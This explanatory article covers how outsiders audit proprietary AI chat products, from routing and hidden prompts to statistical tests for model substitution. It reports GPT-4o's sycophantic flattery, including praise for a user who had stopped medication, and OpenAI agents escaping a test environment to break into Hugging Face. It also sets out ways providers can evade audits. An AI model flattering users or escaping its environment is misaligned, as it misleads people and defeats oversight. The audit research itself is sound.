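# Auditing proprietary AI systems from outside: how failures can be traced to models, prompts, memory and retrieval

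## What is inside a deployed AI product, and what is an outside audit?

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system against a stated claim, expectation or standard. In an outside audit, people independent of the developer examine the system, usually without access to the code, the training data or the trained model. For example, journalists at ProPublica audited COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending, by comparing its scores with what defendants went on to do. Chat products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are harder to audit because the company combines a trained model with instructions, stored facts about the user, search tools and filters, mostly out of the user's sight. The model or any of these additions can cause a bad answer.

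### One message through a chat product

If a user asks ChatGPT whether two medicines are safe together, the product has to choose a model before it can answer. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave this job to a router, software that sends each request to one of several models. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the document OpenAI published with the model to describe its tests and safeguards, the router picked either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. The choice was based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools needed, and phrases such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept retraining the router on live signals, including how often users switched models by hand.

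By late November 2026 users made more of this choice themselves, from a menu, but their selection did not fully determine which model they got. OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a staged rollout in which "Latest" meant GPT-6.2 for people with the new menu and GPT-6 for people with the old one. Free accounts got a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna. ChatGPT automatically switched subscribers on the $200 plan to GPT-5.6 at medium effort when they used up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro.

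OpenAI had reduced automatic routing but not removed it. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*, Instant, the quickest setting, no longer raises its own thinking level, except in workspaces with "specialized medical routing" (where the medicines question might well be handled differently). Older models could still reroute requests for safety or personal finance. Users can also miss a switch, since OpenAI told them in mid-2026 that when Instant passed a request to the Thinking model, the screen might not show it if the reasoning was brief.

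Next the product assembles the input. A language model takes in one long sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), so any text meant to influence the answer has to be in that sequence. The system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions and which users often never see, usually comes first. Anthropic publishes the current and past system prompts for Claude's website and phone apps, but the programmer Willison (2026) noted that it does not do so for its agent products Claude Code and Claude Cowork. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) includes the line "The currently selected version of Claude is Claude Opus 5." So a model that correctly names its version may only be repeating its prompt.

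The model may also receive information from memory, if the user has it on. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved notes, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. A background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" synthesises a memory state from many conversations, so much of this material does not reach the model word for word. Users can read a summary of that state, and sometimes a list of sources under a reply, but OpenAI warns that both can leave things out. Even with memory off, ChatGPT can still make limited use of context in rare, high-risk situations. Anthropic makes a stronger promise in its *Release notes* (2026), which say that everything Claude remembers appears in a list and that the user can edit or delete any item.

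For a question about medicines the product may also search the web and paste in passages from the pages it finds. This step is retrieval. Memory can affect it too, since ChatGPT may use stored details to word the search query, and two people who type the same question can therefore end up with different web pages in the model's input. The conversation so far and the new message complete the sequence. (This order is a simplification. Products differ, and a model with search tools can go back for more pages halfway through an answer.)

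The model now generates its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the serving software picks one, usually with some randomness, and that token is added to the input for the next step. Reasoning models first produce a long intermediate text, whose length depends on a setting called reasoning effort. This setting can change results enough that OpenAI's preview card for GPT-5.6 reported performance as a curve across effort levels instead of a single score. Developers do not run every test at every level. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI measured safety at the lowest settings in deployment, which cover the vast majority of usage, and capabilities at the highest.

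Other programs check the text before or while the user sees it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several of these programs for the model the company released that September. In higher-risk uses, classifiers monitor the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token. If the pattern suggests harmful content, the product pauses the output while a separate check runs, then blocks the answer or lets it continue. For biology and cybersecurity, a fast topic classifier also sends suspect messages to a slower model that can block a reply.

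OpenAI's safeguards vary by interface and account. A monitor that looks for agents going beyond their instructions does not run on Astra in Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's programming interfaces. Accounts that OpenAI rates as higher-risk get a model that refuses more. A refusal can therefore come from the model's ordinary training, a filter, or the account's risk rating, and the user may be unable to tell which.

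### Where the model comes from

The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training fixes before the user asks a question. Pre-training is the first and largest stage. The developer runs a vast body of text through the model and, at each position, adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. The pre-trained model continues text fluently but does not reliably behave as an assistant.

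Developers then fine-tune the model by the same procedure, using prompts paired with the kind of replies they want. The next step is preference tuning. People, or models standing in for them, compare several replies to the same prompt, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. Developers often do this by training a separate "reward model" to predict the comparisons, then training the main model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

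That is one use of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score can also come from a direct check, such as whether a program passes its tests. According to the Astra card, reinforcement learning trained the model to reason before it answers, but the card describes data and training in only a couple of short paragraphs.

### A notation for the parts

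Write $M$ for the trained model, $s$ for the system prompt, $m$ for memory, $r$ for retrieved text, $h$ for the conversation history and $u$ for the user's message. An answer $y$ is then a draw from a probability distribution:

$$y \sim M(s, m, r, h, u)$$

The outsider controls $u$ and sees $y$. Most of $h$ is also visible, because the user has the transcript, but $m$ and $r$ are only partly visible and $s$ is often hidden. The formula doesn't show the router that decides which model serves as $M$, the reasoning effort and other settings that belong to $M$, or the filter that may alter or withhold $y$ before anyone reads it. The five inputs are not independent, since a change in $m$ can change the search query and therefore $r$.

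Suppose the product wrongly answers that the two medicines are safe together. Several causes could produce this same $y$. The weights may encode a false association. The system prompt may require short answers, which led the model to omit a warning. Memory may hold an old prescription, or the search may have returned a bad page. The answer could also be a chance result of sampling that would occur once in fifty tries, or the result of an interaction, where the bad page causes harm only in combination with the instruction to be brief.

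Published safety scores don't always describe the product people use. OpenAI ran the Astra card's tests on difficult, production-style prompts without the system-level safeguards, so those scores describe only the model.

### Detecting, attributing and checking claims

According to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), an audit needs evidence, a specific claim, a scope that names the system or components under examination, and criteria for judging whether the claim holds. Usage of the word "audit" varies. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "assessment" for any activity that measures a system's properties (evaluation), confirms a specific claim (verification), or does both. The frontier AI audits they propose are third-party assessments with deep, secure access to non-public information. Most outside work on chat products would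 not meet that standard. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, is less strict about access but stricter about independence, and he classes a product team's examination of its own product as evaluation or assurance rather than auditing. On any of these accounts, an external auditor belongs to a different organisation from the one under audit.

Three jobs often go under the one name, and they need different evidence.

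Detecting a failure means showing that the answers fall short of some standard. This can require only $u$, $y$ and the standard, though the standard may be hard to settle. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recounts the COMPAS case, in which ProPublica pointed to racial disparities in false positives, people whom the tool wrongly marked as likely to reoffend. The developer replied that the tool was calibrated across groups, so a given score meant the same risk for each. The two sides drew opposite conclusions from the same data, and neither conclusion showed which part of the tool produced the disparity.

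Attribution means establishing which component, or combination of components, caused the failure. This depends on comparing what happened with what would have happened if that component had been different. An engineer inside the company can change the system prompt, keep everything else fixed and run the question again, while an outsider can freely vary only $u$.

Checking a developer's explanation of a failure is a separate task. Suppose the company says that a faulty system prompt caused the wrong answer about medicines and that it has replaced the prompt. An outsider can ask the question a few hundred more times and find that the wrong answer no longer appears. But a new filter on drug questions or an unannounced retraining of the model could produce the same result. To confirm the company's explanation, the auditor would need the old and new prompts, the date of the change, and some evidence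 that nothing else changed at the same time.

Auditability is the degree to which a system produces, keeps and exposes the evidence an auditor needs to reach a justified finding. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from auditing, which is the work of reconstructing what happened, and from accountability, which is the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and who or what was responsible. In the paper's scheme, a defensible verdict states the action, its context, whether the action broke a policy, which component or chain of components was responsible, and how well the record resists tampering.

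They also allow for a verdict of "undecidable". If a rule requires an agent to get approval before using a certain tool, but the log has no field for approvals, the log cannot show whether the agent broke the rule, however many events it contains. Their paper concerns agents, but chat transcripts have the same problem. If only $u$ and $y$ were saved, without the $s$, $m$ and $r$ in force that day, attribution will often be undecidable. Privacy protections can make the problem worse. OpenAI cannot always explain in detail why its monitor stopped a conversation, because it has promised some customers to retain no data.

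### Four kinds of access

The usual terms for what an auditor can see come from software testing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) adapted them to AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* and added a category of their own, outside-the-box access.

With **black-box access** the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs, nothing more. A student who puts the medicines question to an ordinary account 500 times and counts the wrong answers has black-box access. Casper and colleagues point out that it conceals which subsystems exist, so an auditor cannot study a filter apart from the model behind it. (As their title suggests, they think it too little for a rigorous audit; *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends it as the necessary minimum.)

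**Grey-box access** adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities of individual tokens. The outside firms that attacked Astra's safeguards had this kind of access through OpenAI's testing interface, which gave them feedback that ordinary users never get on blocking decisions at different stages.

**White-box access** lets the auditor inspect the weights and activations, run the model, and retrain it to see what changes. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) used it on four language models with public weights, training small networks to tell lies from honest replies using the models' hidden layers. An auditor with only the weights can examine $M$ but not what a company puts in $s$, $m$ or $r$.

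**Outside-the-box access** covers information about the system: training data, code, change logs and internal test results. This information ranges from sparse to very detailed. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives little detail, but it establishes that Astra is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier model. A dated log of system prompt changes would be far more useful for tracing a recent failure.

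For experiments, Goyal and colleagues rank model access on a numbered scale, from outputs alone through token probabilities to successive hidden layers. The access outside auditors get in practice is harder to rank. In 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that the only external investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the researchers' report. The researchers could not query the main model involved, so in that respect they had less access than a paying customer normally has to a released model.

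### Who audits, and what they usually see

A developer's own staff have the deepest view. For everyone else the typical position looks roughly like this, building on the list of auditors that Vadlamani and colleagues give:

| Auditor | Usual view | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulators | Grey-box to white-box, plus documents and logs, where the law gives them the power | Checking compliance with safety or privacy rules |
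| Firms working for the developer | Grey-box, under contract | Four private companies attacking Astra's safeguards |
| Specialist evaluators, including government institutes | Often a model before release, sometimes in a special configuration | SecureBio, testing which biology requests Astra refuses |
| Academics and civil society groups | Black-box for commercial products, white-box for models with public weights | Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection tests |
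| Journalists | Black-box, plus whatever records and sources they can find | ProPublica on COMPAS |
| Customers | Black-box, plus their own logs and settings | A business tracing a bad answer from its own assistant |

Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant deeper access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Auditors with only black-box access have more freedom and have found ways to learn more from that access. Diakopoulos lists "sock puppets", accounts that an auditor runs to imitate users, and data donation, in which real users hand over records of what a system showed them. Donated records reflect real use better, and for a chat product they also include the effects of real memories and histories, which a fresh test account lacks.

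Business customers have an intermediate level of access. An administrator of a ChatGPT Enterprise workspace can look up which models an employee may use and which setting determines this. The administrator can also receive alerts when OpenAI's monitor flags an agent as possibly exceeding its instructions. The lookup shows saved settings but does not record which model answered a particular message.

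Often no single organisation holds all the parts of an AI product. A clinic's chatbot may run on one company's model, another's search index and the clinic's own prompt, so tracing a bad answer would take cooperation from all three. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed audits of how such components work together and found that nearly 75% took an internal approach.

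## How do developers combine and change the parts?

Developers keep retraining the models in their chat products after launch, often without changing the name. In the year after OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024, it released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. Much of what outsiders know about the process comes from *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's post-mortem on an update that went wrong.

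### How a model update reaches users

OpenAI starts from a pre-trained model and redoes the later training. Staff work on many small adjustments, such as fresher data or a new reward signal, and test each one separately before merging them into a single model. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's responses on qualities such as correctness, safety and appeal to users. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts, which shapes the model's behaviour.

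OpenAI then checks the merged model in four ways. Offline evaluations test it on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff talk to it at length, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Safety evaluations can block a launch, though in early 2025 the blocking ones mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Finally, in an A/B test, a small number of users get the new model, and OpenAI looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between paired answers and how much they use the product.

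Developers may choose among more than one merged model. For the April 2025 update, OpenAI engineers built many versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different recipe, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Only the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores went on to A/B tests.

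OpenAI releases the winning version to all users in stages and continues to monitor it. In June 2025, the company withdrew a snapshot of its o4-mini model after less than a week because automated monitoring detected an increase in flagged content.

### Changes outside the model

Developers change prompts, default settings and routing on separate schedules. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant in January 2026 to make the model more conversational. Less than three weeks later, it updated GPT-5.2 Instant again, in ChatGPT and the API (the interface through which other companies' software calls a model), to make its tone more measured. A user who noticed both shifts could not have told from the chats that the first came from the prompt.

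Settings can also change by accident. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the Standard and Light thinking times of GPT-5.2 Thinking because users preferred faster responses. The same change unintentionally lowered the Extended setting, which OpenAI restored on February 4. For 25 days, users who chose Extended got less reasoning than before under the same model name. The release notes have no entry for January 10 and describe all of these changes in a single entry dated February 4.

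Developers sometimes change two components at once. OpenAI had been routing conversations that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models. In October 2025 it retrained GPT-5 Instant to handle these conversations better and began routing them to that model too. Anyone who compared ChatGPT's handling of distress before and after the update would have measured the combined effect of both changes.

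### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. Its release note described better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive. Users soon found that ChatGPT was flattering them absurdly. When one person mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, collects worse examples, including a reply that praised a user who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to seek approval at the expense of honesty.

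Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI first explained the problem publicly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post in which it admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback. The longer post-mortem followed on May 2.

According to that second account, the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, although the company had no evidence that it did so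 broadly.

A simple model of training shows how harmless-looking changes can do this. Suppose the reward for a reply is a weighted sum,

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

where $r_i$ is the reply's score on signal $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight of that signal. Suppose also that the primary signal costs a flattering reply 1 point compared with a candid one, and that two proposed changes would each give 0.6 points back. With either change alone, flattery still scores 0.4 points below candour and training discourages it. With both, flattery scores 0.2 points above candour and training encourages it. The rewards merely add up, but the behaviour reverses, so tests of each change by itself could look fine. (These numbers are invented. OpenAI gave no weights, and it did not explain how the memory and data changes affected the reward.)

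OpenAI tested the merged model but missed the fault because none of the evaluations it used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such an evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The A/B test was arguably misleading, because thumbs ratings were among its measures and a model trained to earn them would tend to do well. Users preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and four employees told the newspaper that users were also more likely to return to it daily. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the user data and later called that the wrong decision.

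The company's account and the newspaper's don't quite match. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss that problem before the launch. The newspaper also reports one cause, too much weight on exchanges that users had liked, while OpenAI described several changes that "may have played a part". OpenAI could help decide between these explanations with an ablation, retraining the model without the thumbs signal, then without the memory change, and so on, and comparing the results. The post-mortem reports no such experiment. The case is therefore good evidence that changes can pass their separate tests and still produce a bad model when merged, but weaker evidence that it took a combination of changes to cause this fault.

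The fault was in the model's weights, but outsiders had been looking at the system prompt. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, had posted that the company "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". Willison (2025) then published a comparison of the prompts from before and after the fix, which another user had extracted from ChatGPT. The old prompt told the model to match the user's "vibe", and the new one told it to avoid sycophantic flattery. OpenAI then confirmed that the "vibe" line was not the cause, and other observers reported that the line had been there for much longer. The new prompt was a temporary workaround, so a prompt change that reduces a problem does not show that the prompt caused it. In July the Georgetown brief still quoted McLaughlin's post without the correction.

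Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rollback restored a version from late March, called GG, that was also sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. An auditor who treated GG as a non-sycophantic baseline would have underestimated the problem.

Willison had called OpenAI's first post "relatively thin" but was delighted with the post-mortem that followed, which he compared to a good report on a service outage. The Georgetown authors were less satisfied, noting that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. They also asked who had approved the update, how it had scored on internal safety metrics and what score it had needed. Their complaints are reasonable, because the post-mortem explains the decision to launch far better than it explains the training.

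OpenAI also admitted that its release notes had contained too little information, and promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. The notes for its four Instant updates between February and May 2026 describe improvements in style and accuracy, and one announces the loss of a writing feature, but none explains known limitations in how the model behaves.

### Why two people can get different systems

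API customers can often request a snapshot, a fixed version of a model, by its dated name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Other names can be reassigned to newer versions. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI released a new GPT-4o simultaneously in ChatGPT and under the API name chatgpt-4o-latest, and planned to bring the improvements to a dated model weeks later.

The same name can also refer to different things in the app and the API. At launch, OpenAI told developers that "GPT-5" in ChatGPT meant the whole routed system, while the API offered GPT-5 in three sizes. When OpenAI later made GPT-5 "warmer", a developer asked in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy* whether the change applied only to ChatGPT. In late 2026, the "GPT-6" option in ChatGPT covers two models. OpenAI says GPT-6 Sol answers at the ordinary thinking levels and GPT-6 Astra at the Pro level.

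A/B tests give different versions of the same app to different users. During the April 2025 tests, two colleagues who both thought they were using GPT-4o could have been using different model weights.

Subscriptions also affect more than the choice of model. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026) reported that every ChatGPT user would get GPT-5.5 Instant that May, but that the new personalisation features would go first to Plus and Pro subscribers on the web. Two people could therefore have the same $M$ but different $m$. From March 2026, paid users who reached their usage limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking got GPT-5.4 mini, a model that never appeared in the menu. OpenAI warned that the limit for free users in the GPT-5.5 period could depend on the market and on system conditions. It also let administrators redirect their whole workspace's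 automatic reasoning requests to a smaller model.

OpenAI kept retraining GPT-5's router, so the answer to the same question could come from a different model a month later, even if neither model had changed. Outsiders could not inspect how the router selected models, and *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* lists its architecture among the details OpenAI did not disclose.

Anthropic reroutes some requests for safety and, after early problems, now does so openly. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, classifiers flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competitor), and the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered them instead. Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that it would tell users each time. Claude Mythos 5, released to a small group of approved organisations, used the same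 weights as Fable 5 with safeguards lifted in some areas.

Another safeguard let Fable 5 give altered or degraded answers to some requests without telling the user (WinBuzzer, 2026). WinBuzzer describes these as suspected distillation requests, but the Anthropic post it reproduces refers to "frontier LLM development", meaning work on building advanced language models. Anthropic estimated that the restriction affected about 0.03% of traffic, but it fell heavily on people who build or test models, and they could easily have mistaken a deliberately weakened answer for a limit of the model. Within days of the launch, Anthropic apologised and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. It warned that visible safeguards might be easier to get around and might catch more harmless requests while it tuned them.

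As of late 2026, the Claude apps show a notice when they switch models and label the reply with the model that wrote it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that Opus 5 takes over for biology and frontier model development, and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. The classifiers that trigger the switch read everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results. Two users can therefore type the same harmless question and get different models because of something in one user's memory. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. API customers have to set up the fallback themselves, and until they do, a flagged request stops. Classifier updates also reach platforms at different times. In August 2026, a new biology classifier reached Anthropic's own apps and platform before Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's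 clouds.

### How long old versions stay available

An auditor who wants to rerun an old failure needs the old model, and developers retire models quickly. OpenAI promises API customers at least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days, whereas an undated older version of the page, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations*, promised six months. Recent retirements show the range:

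| Model | Notice given | Leaves the developer's API | Length of notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 3 | June 30, 2025 | January 5, 2026 | About 6 months |
| GPT-5 | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 | 6 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 30, 2026 | November 30, 2026 | 2 months |
| GPT-4o | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | 3 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 23, 2026 | January 22, 2027 | 2 months |

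GPT-4o's three months seem short for a model that was presumably generally available. Google also retires models, and AI Tools History Archive's *AI API deprecations and model retirements* lists June 1, 2026 as the shutdown date for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires models, researchers lose ones they need for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again, but it has set no date. Some cloud partners set their own retirement schedules, so a model retired from Anthropic's API may still be running elsewhere. Developers also withdraw controls. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's API no longer accepts the temperature setting, which adjusts how randomly the model picks each token, so an auditor can't lower it to make repeated answers more alike.

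Models usually disappear from the apps sooner than from the API. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date, and GPT-5.1 a month later. Old GPT-5.1 conversations automatically continued on newer models, so one transcript can contain answers from two models. GPT-5.1 stays in the API until April 2027, but the API may not offer the version that failed. For example, the two GPT-4o snapshots that OpenAI will shut down in January date from August and November 2024, so neither is the version whose answers flattered users in April 2025.

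## Can an outsider tell which version is running, and whether it has changed?

In the spring of 2023, many regular ChatGPT users became convinced that GPT-4 was getting worse, and OpenAI denied that it had degraded the model. That summer, in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 that OpenAI offered through its API. They asked both snapshots whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about what random guessing would score, since half the numbers were prime. Its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. The older GPT-3.5 improved on the same task, from 49.6% to 76.2%.

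Two runs of the same model normally differ somewhat, because models choose tokens partly at random. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same opinion survey twice, 2.8% of answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% of answers changed, far more than chance would produce.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that people were misreading the study, which measured behaviour, as evidence of lost capability. The first version of the study tested only prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June one almost always "composite", so they concluded that neither was really checking for factors. The study also marked the June model down on programming because it wrapped its code in formatting marks that stopped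 the code from running.

Chen and colleagues address part of this in their revised text. After they removed the formatting, GPT-4's share of correct programs rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. They also added 500 composite numbers to the prime-number test, but GPT-4's performance still dropped. The two groups probably disagree on this test because they chose composites differently. Narayanan and Kapoor removed every number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random. At least half of the random composites should have been divisible by 2 or 3, and the March model seems to have correctly labeled many of these easy ones.

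The study is therefore good evidence that GPT-4's behaviour changed, but poor evidence that it became less capable. Zou himself told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very hard to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that this distinction is little comfort to a customer whose software breaks when the answer format changes.

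OpenAI had labelled these two snapshots as different versions, but someone who suspects an unannounced change first has to show that there are two versions.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of observations could plausibly have come from the same source. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applies one to language models, comparing a reference sample with a sample from the API being audited. If the developer has published the weights, the auditor can run them on a trusted machine to produce the reference sample and test whether the API is serving that model. For a closed model such as Claude, the reference can only be the API's own earlier answers, so the test can show that something has changed but can't identify the version.

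The procedure is roughly this:

1. Choose about 25 prompts and collect around 10 answers to each from both sources, cut off at 50 tokens.
2. Take two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token. Do this for every such pair.
3. Average the counts for pairs within the reference ($\bar k_{PP}$), pairs within the API sample ($\bar k_{QQ}$), and pairs with one answer from each ($\bar k_{PQ}$).
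4. Combine them into a single distance, called the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\text{MMD} = \bar k_{PP} + \bar k_{QQ} - 2\,\bar k_{PQ}$$

If both sources run the same model, answers resemble each other as much across the two samples as within them, and the distance is close to zero. Suppose that pairs within each sample share 12 tokens on average, and pairs across the samples share 9. The distance is then 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To find out whether 6 is large, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two samples at random, recalculates the distance, and repeats this 1,000 times. If only 8 of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the p-value is 0.008 and the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

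Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, either by adding a watermark or by quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. With 10 answers per prompt, the test's median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) was 77.4%. The test was much weaker when the only difference was between 32-bit and 16-bit weights.

They then audited 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar. They counted an endpoint as different only if it matched neither the full-precision nor the 16-bit version of Meta's weights. Eleven were different, including all of Perplexity's, whose version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. None of Together AI's endpoints were different.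 The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI.

A failed test could mean heavy quantisation, a wrongly implemented setting or a different model, and finding out which takes other experiments.

### Later tests, and how a provider can defeat them

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several easy ways for a provider to hide a substitution. The provider can send only some requests to the cheaper model, and when a quantised copy supplied 20% of the answers, the MMD test did no better than chance. It can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send those to the genuine model. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much, since a system prompt telling other companies' models that they were Meta's LLaMA was usually enough to change their answer. Software that learns to recognise a model's writing style also failed on quantised copies, with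 about 50% accuracy.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that is harder for a provider to notice. The auditor takes prompts from real conversations and sends each one to the API only once. For each prompt, the auditor also generates 100 answers from a local copy of the claimed model. The local model then scores all 101 answers by how high each token ranks among its predictions for the next token. If the API is running the same model, its answers should place anywhere from 1st to 101st equally often. Clustering at one end suggests a different model.

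The method therefore needs the genuine weights, but only text from the API. It detected 4-bit copies of three models more often than the MMD test did. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit copies of Gemma or Mistral. Zhu and colleagues also found that the MMD test falsely flagged Mistral on Hugging Face's service every time, because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. The difference mostly disappeared when they put the space back.

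Honest providers cause a bigger version of this problem because they choose their own temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts, usually without documenting them, and all of these change the text. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, treats any of these configurations as legitimate. When the company recalibrated the MMD and rank tests to tolerate them, neither test could detect a provider that used another model to answer 10% of 200 requests.

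TokenRhythm's alternative relies on the fact that an honest change of settings tends to shift all the answers together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that look odd. The auditor runs each answer through the claimed model and calculates

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

where $s_t$ is how surprising token $t$ was to the model, $H_t$ is the surprise the model would expect at that point, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of that surprise. The auditor then finds the temperature at which the batch as a whole looks typical, and counts the answers whose $z$ is still above 3.

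With 200 requests, the method detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. It detected nothing in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. The company designed the method and adapted the rival tests, so the method's margin over them deserves some caution, but the underlying problem of variation among honest endpoints seems real.

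#### Monitoring closed models

Outsiders don't have the weights of GPT-6 or Claude, so they have to look for changes over time. Some APIs return the probabilities of the likeliest tokens with the text. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and asked for one token back, with its probabilities. The probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, partly because the servers process requests in batches of varying size. The researchers therefore averaged the log probabilities over 24 requests, compared each average with the next, and reported a change only when the gap was at least 12 standard deviations above its usual level.

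Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models with public weights. They found none at 19 OpenAI endpoints, though their strict threshold could have missed small changes. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. An hourly check would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. When the researchers asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply, so most of the 37 remain unconfirmed.

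A provider can defeat this method by withholding the probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned them, and Cai and colleagues reported that Anthropic's API did not in March 2025. A provider could also store its old responses to very short prompts and keep sending them after a change.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to do something similar with text alone. They look for prompts to which the model's two likeliest first tokens are almost exactly tied. If $\Delta$ is the gap between the two tokens' scores and $T$ is the temperature, then, ignoring all other tokens, the first one appears with probability

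$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

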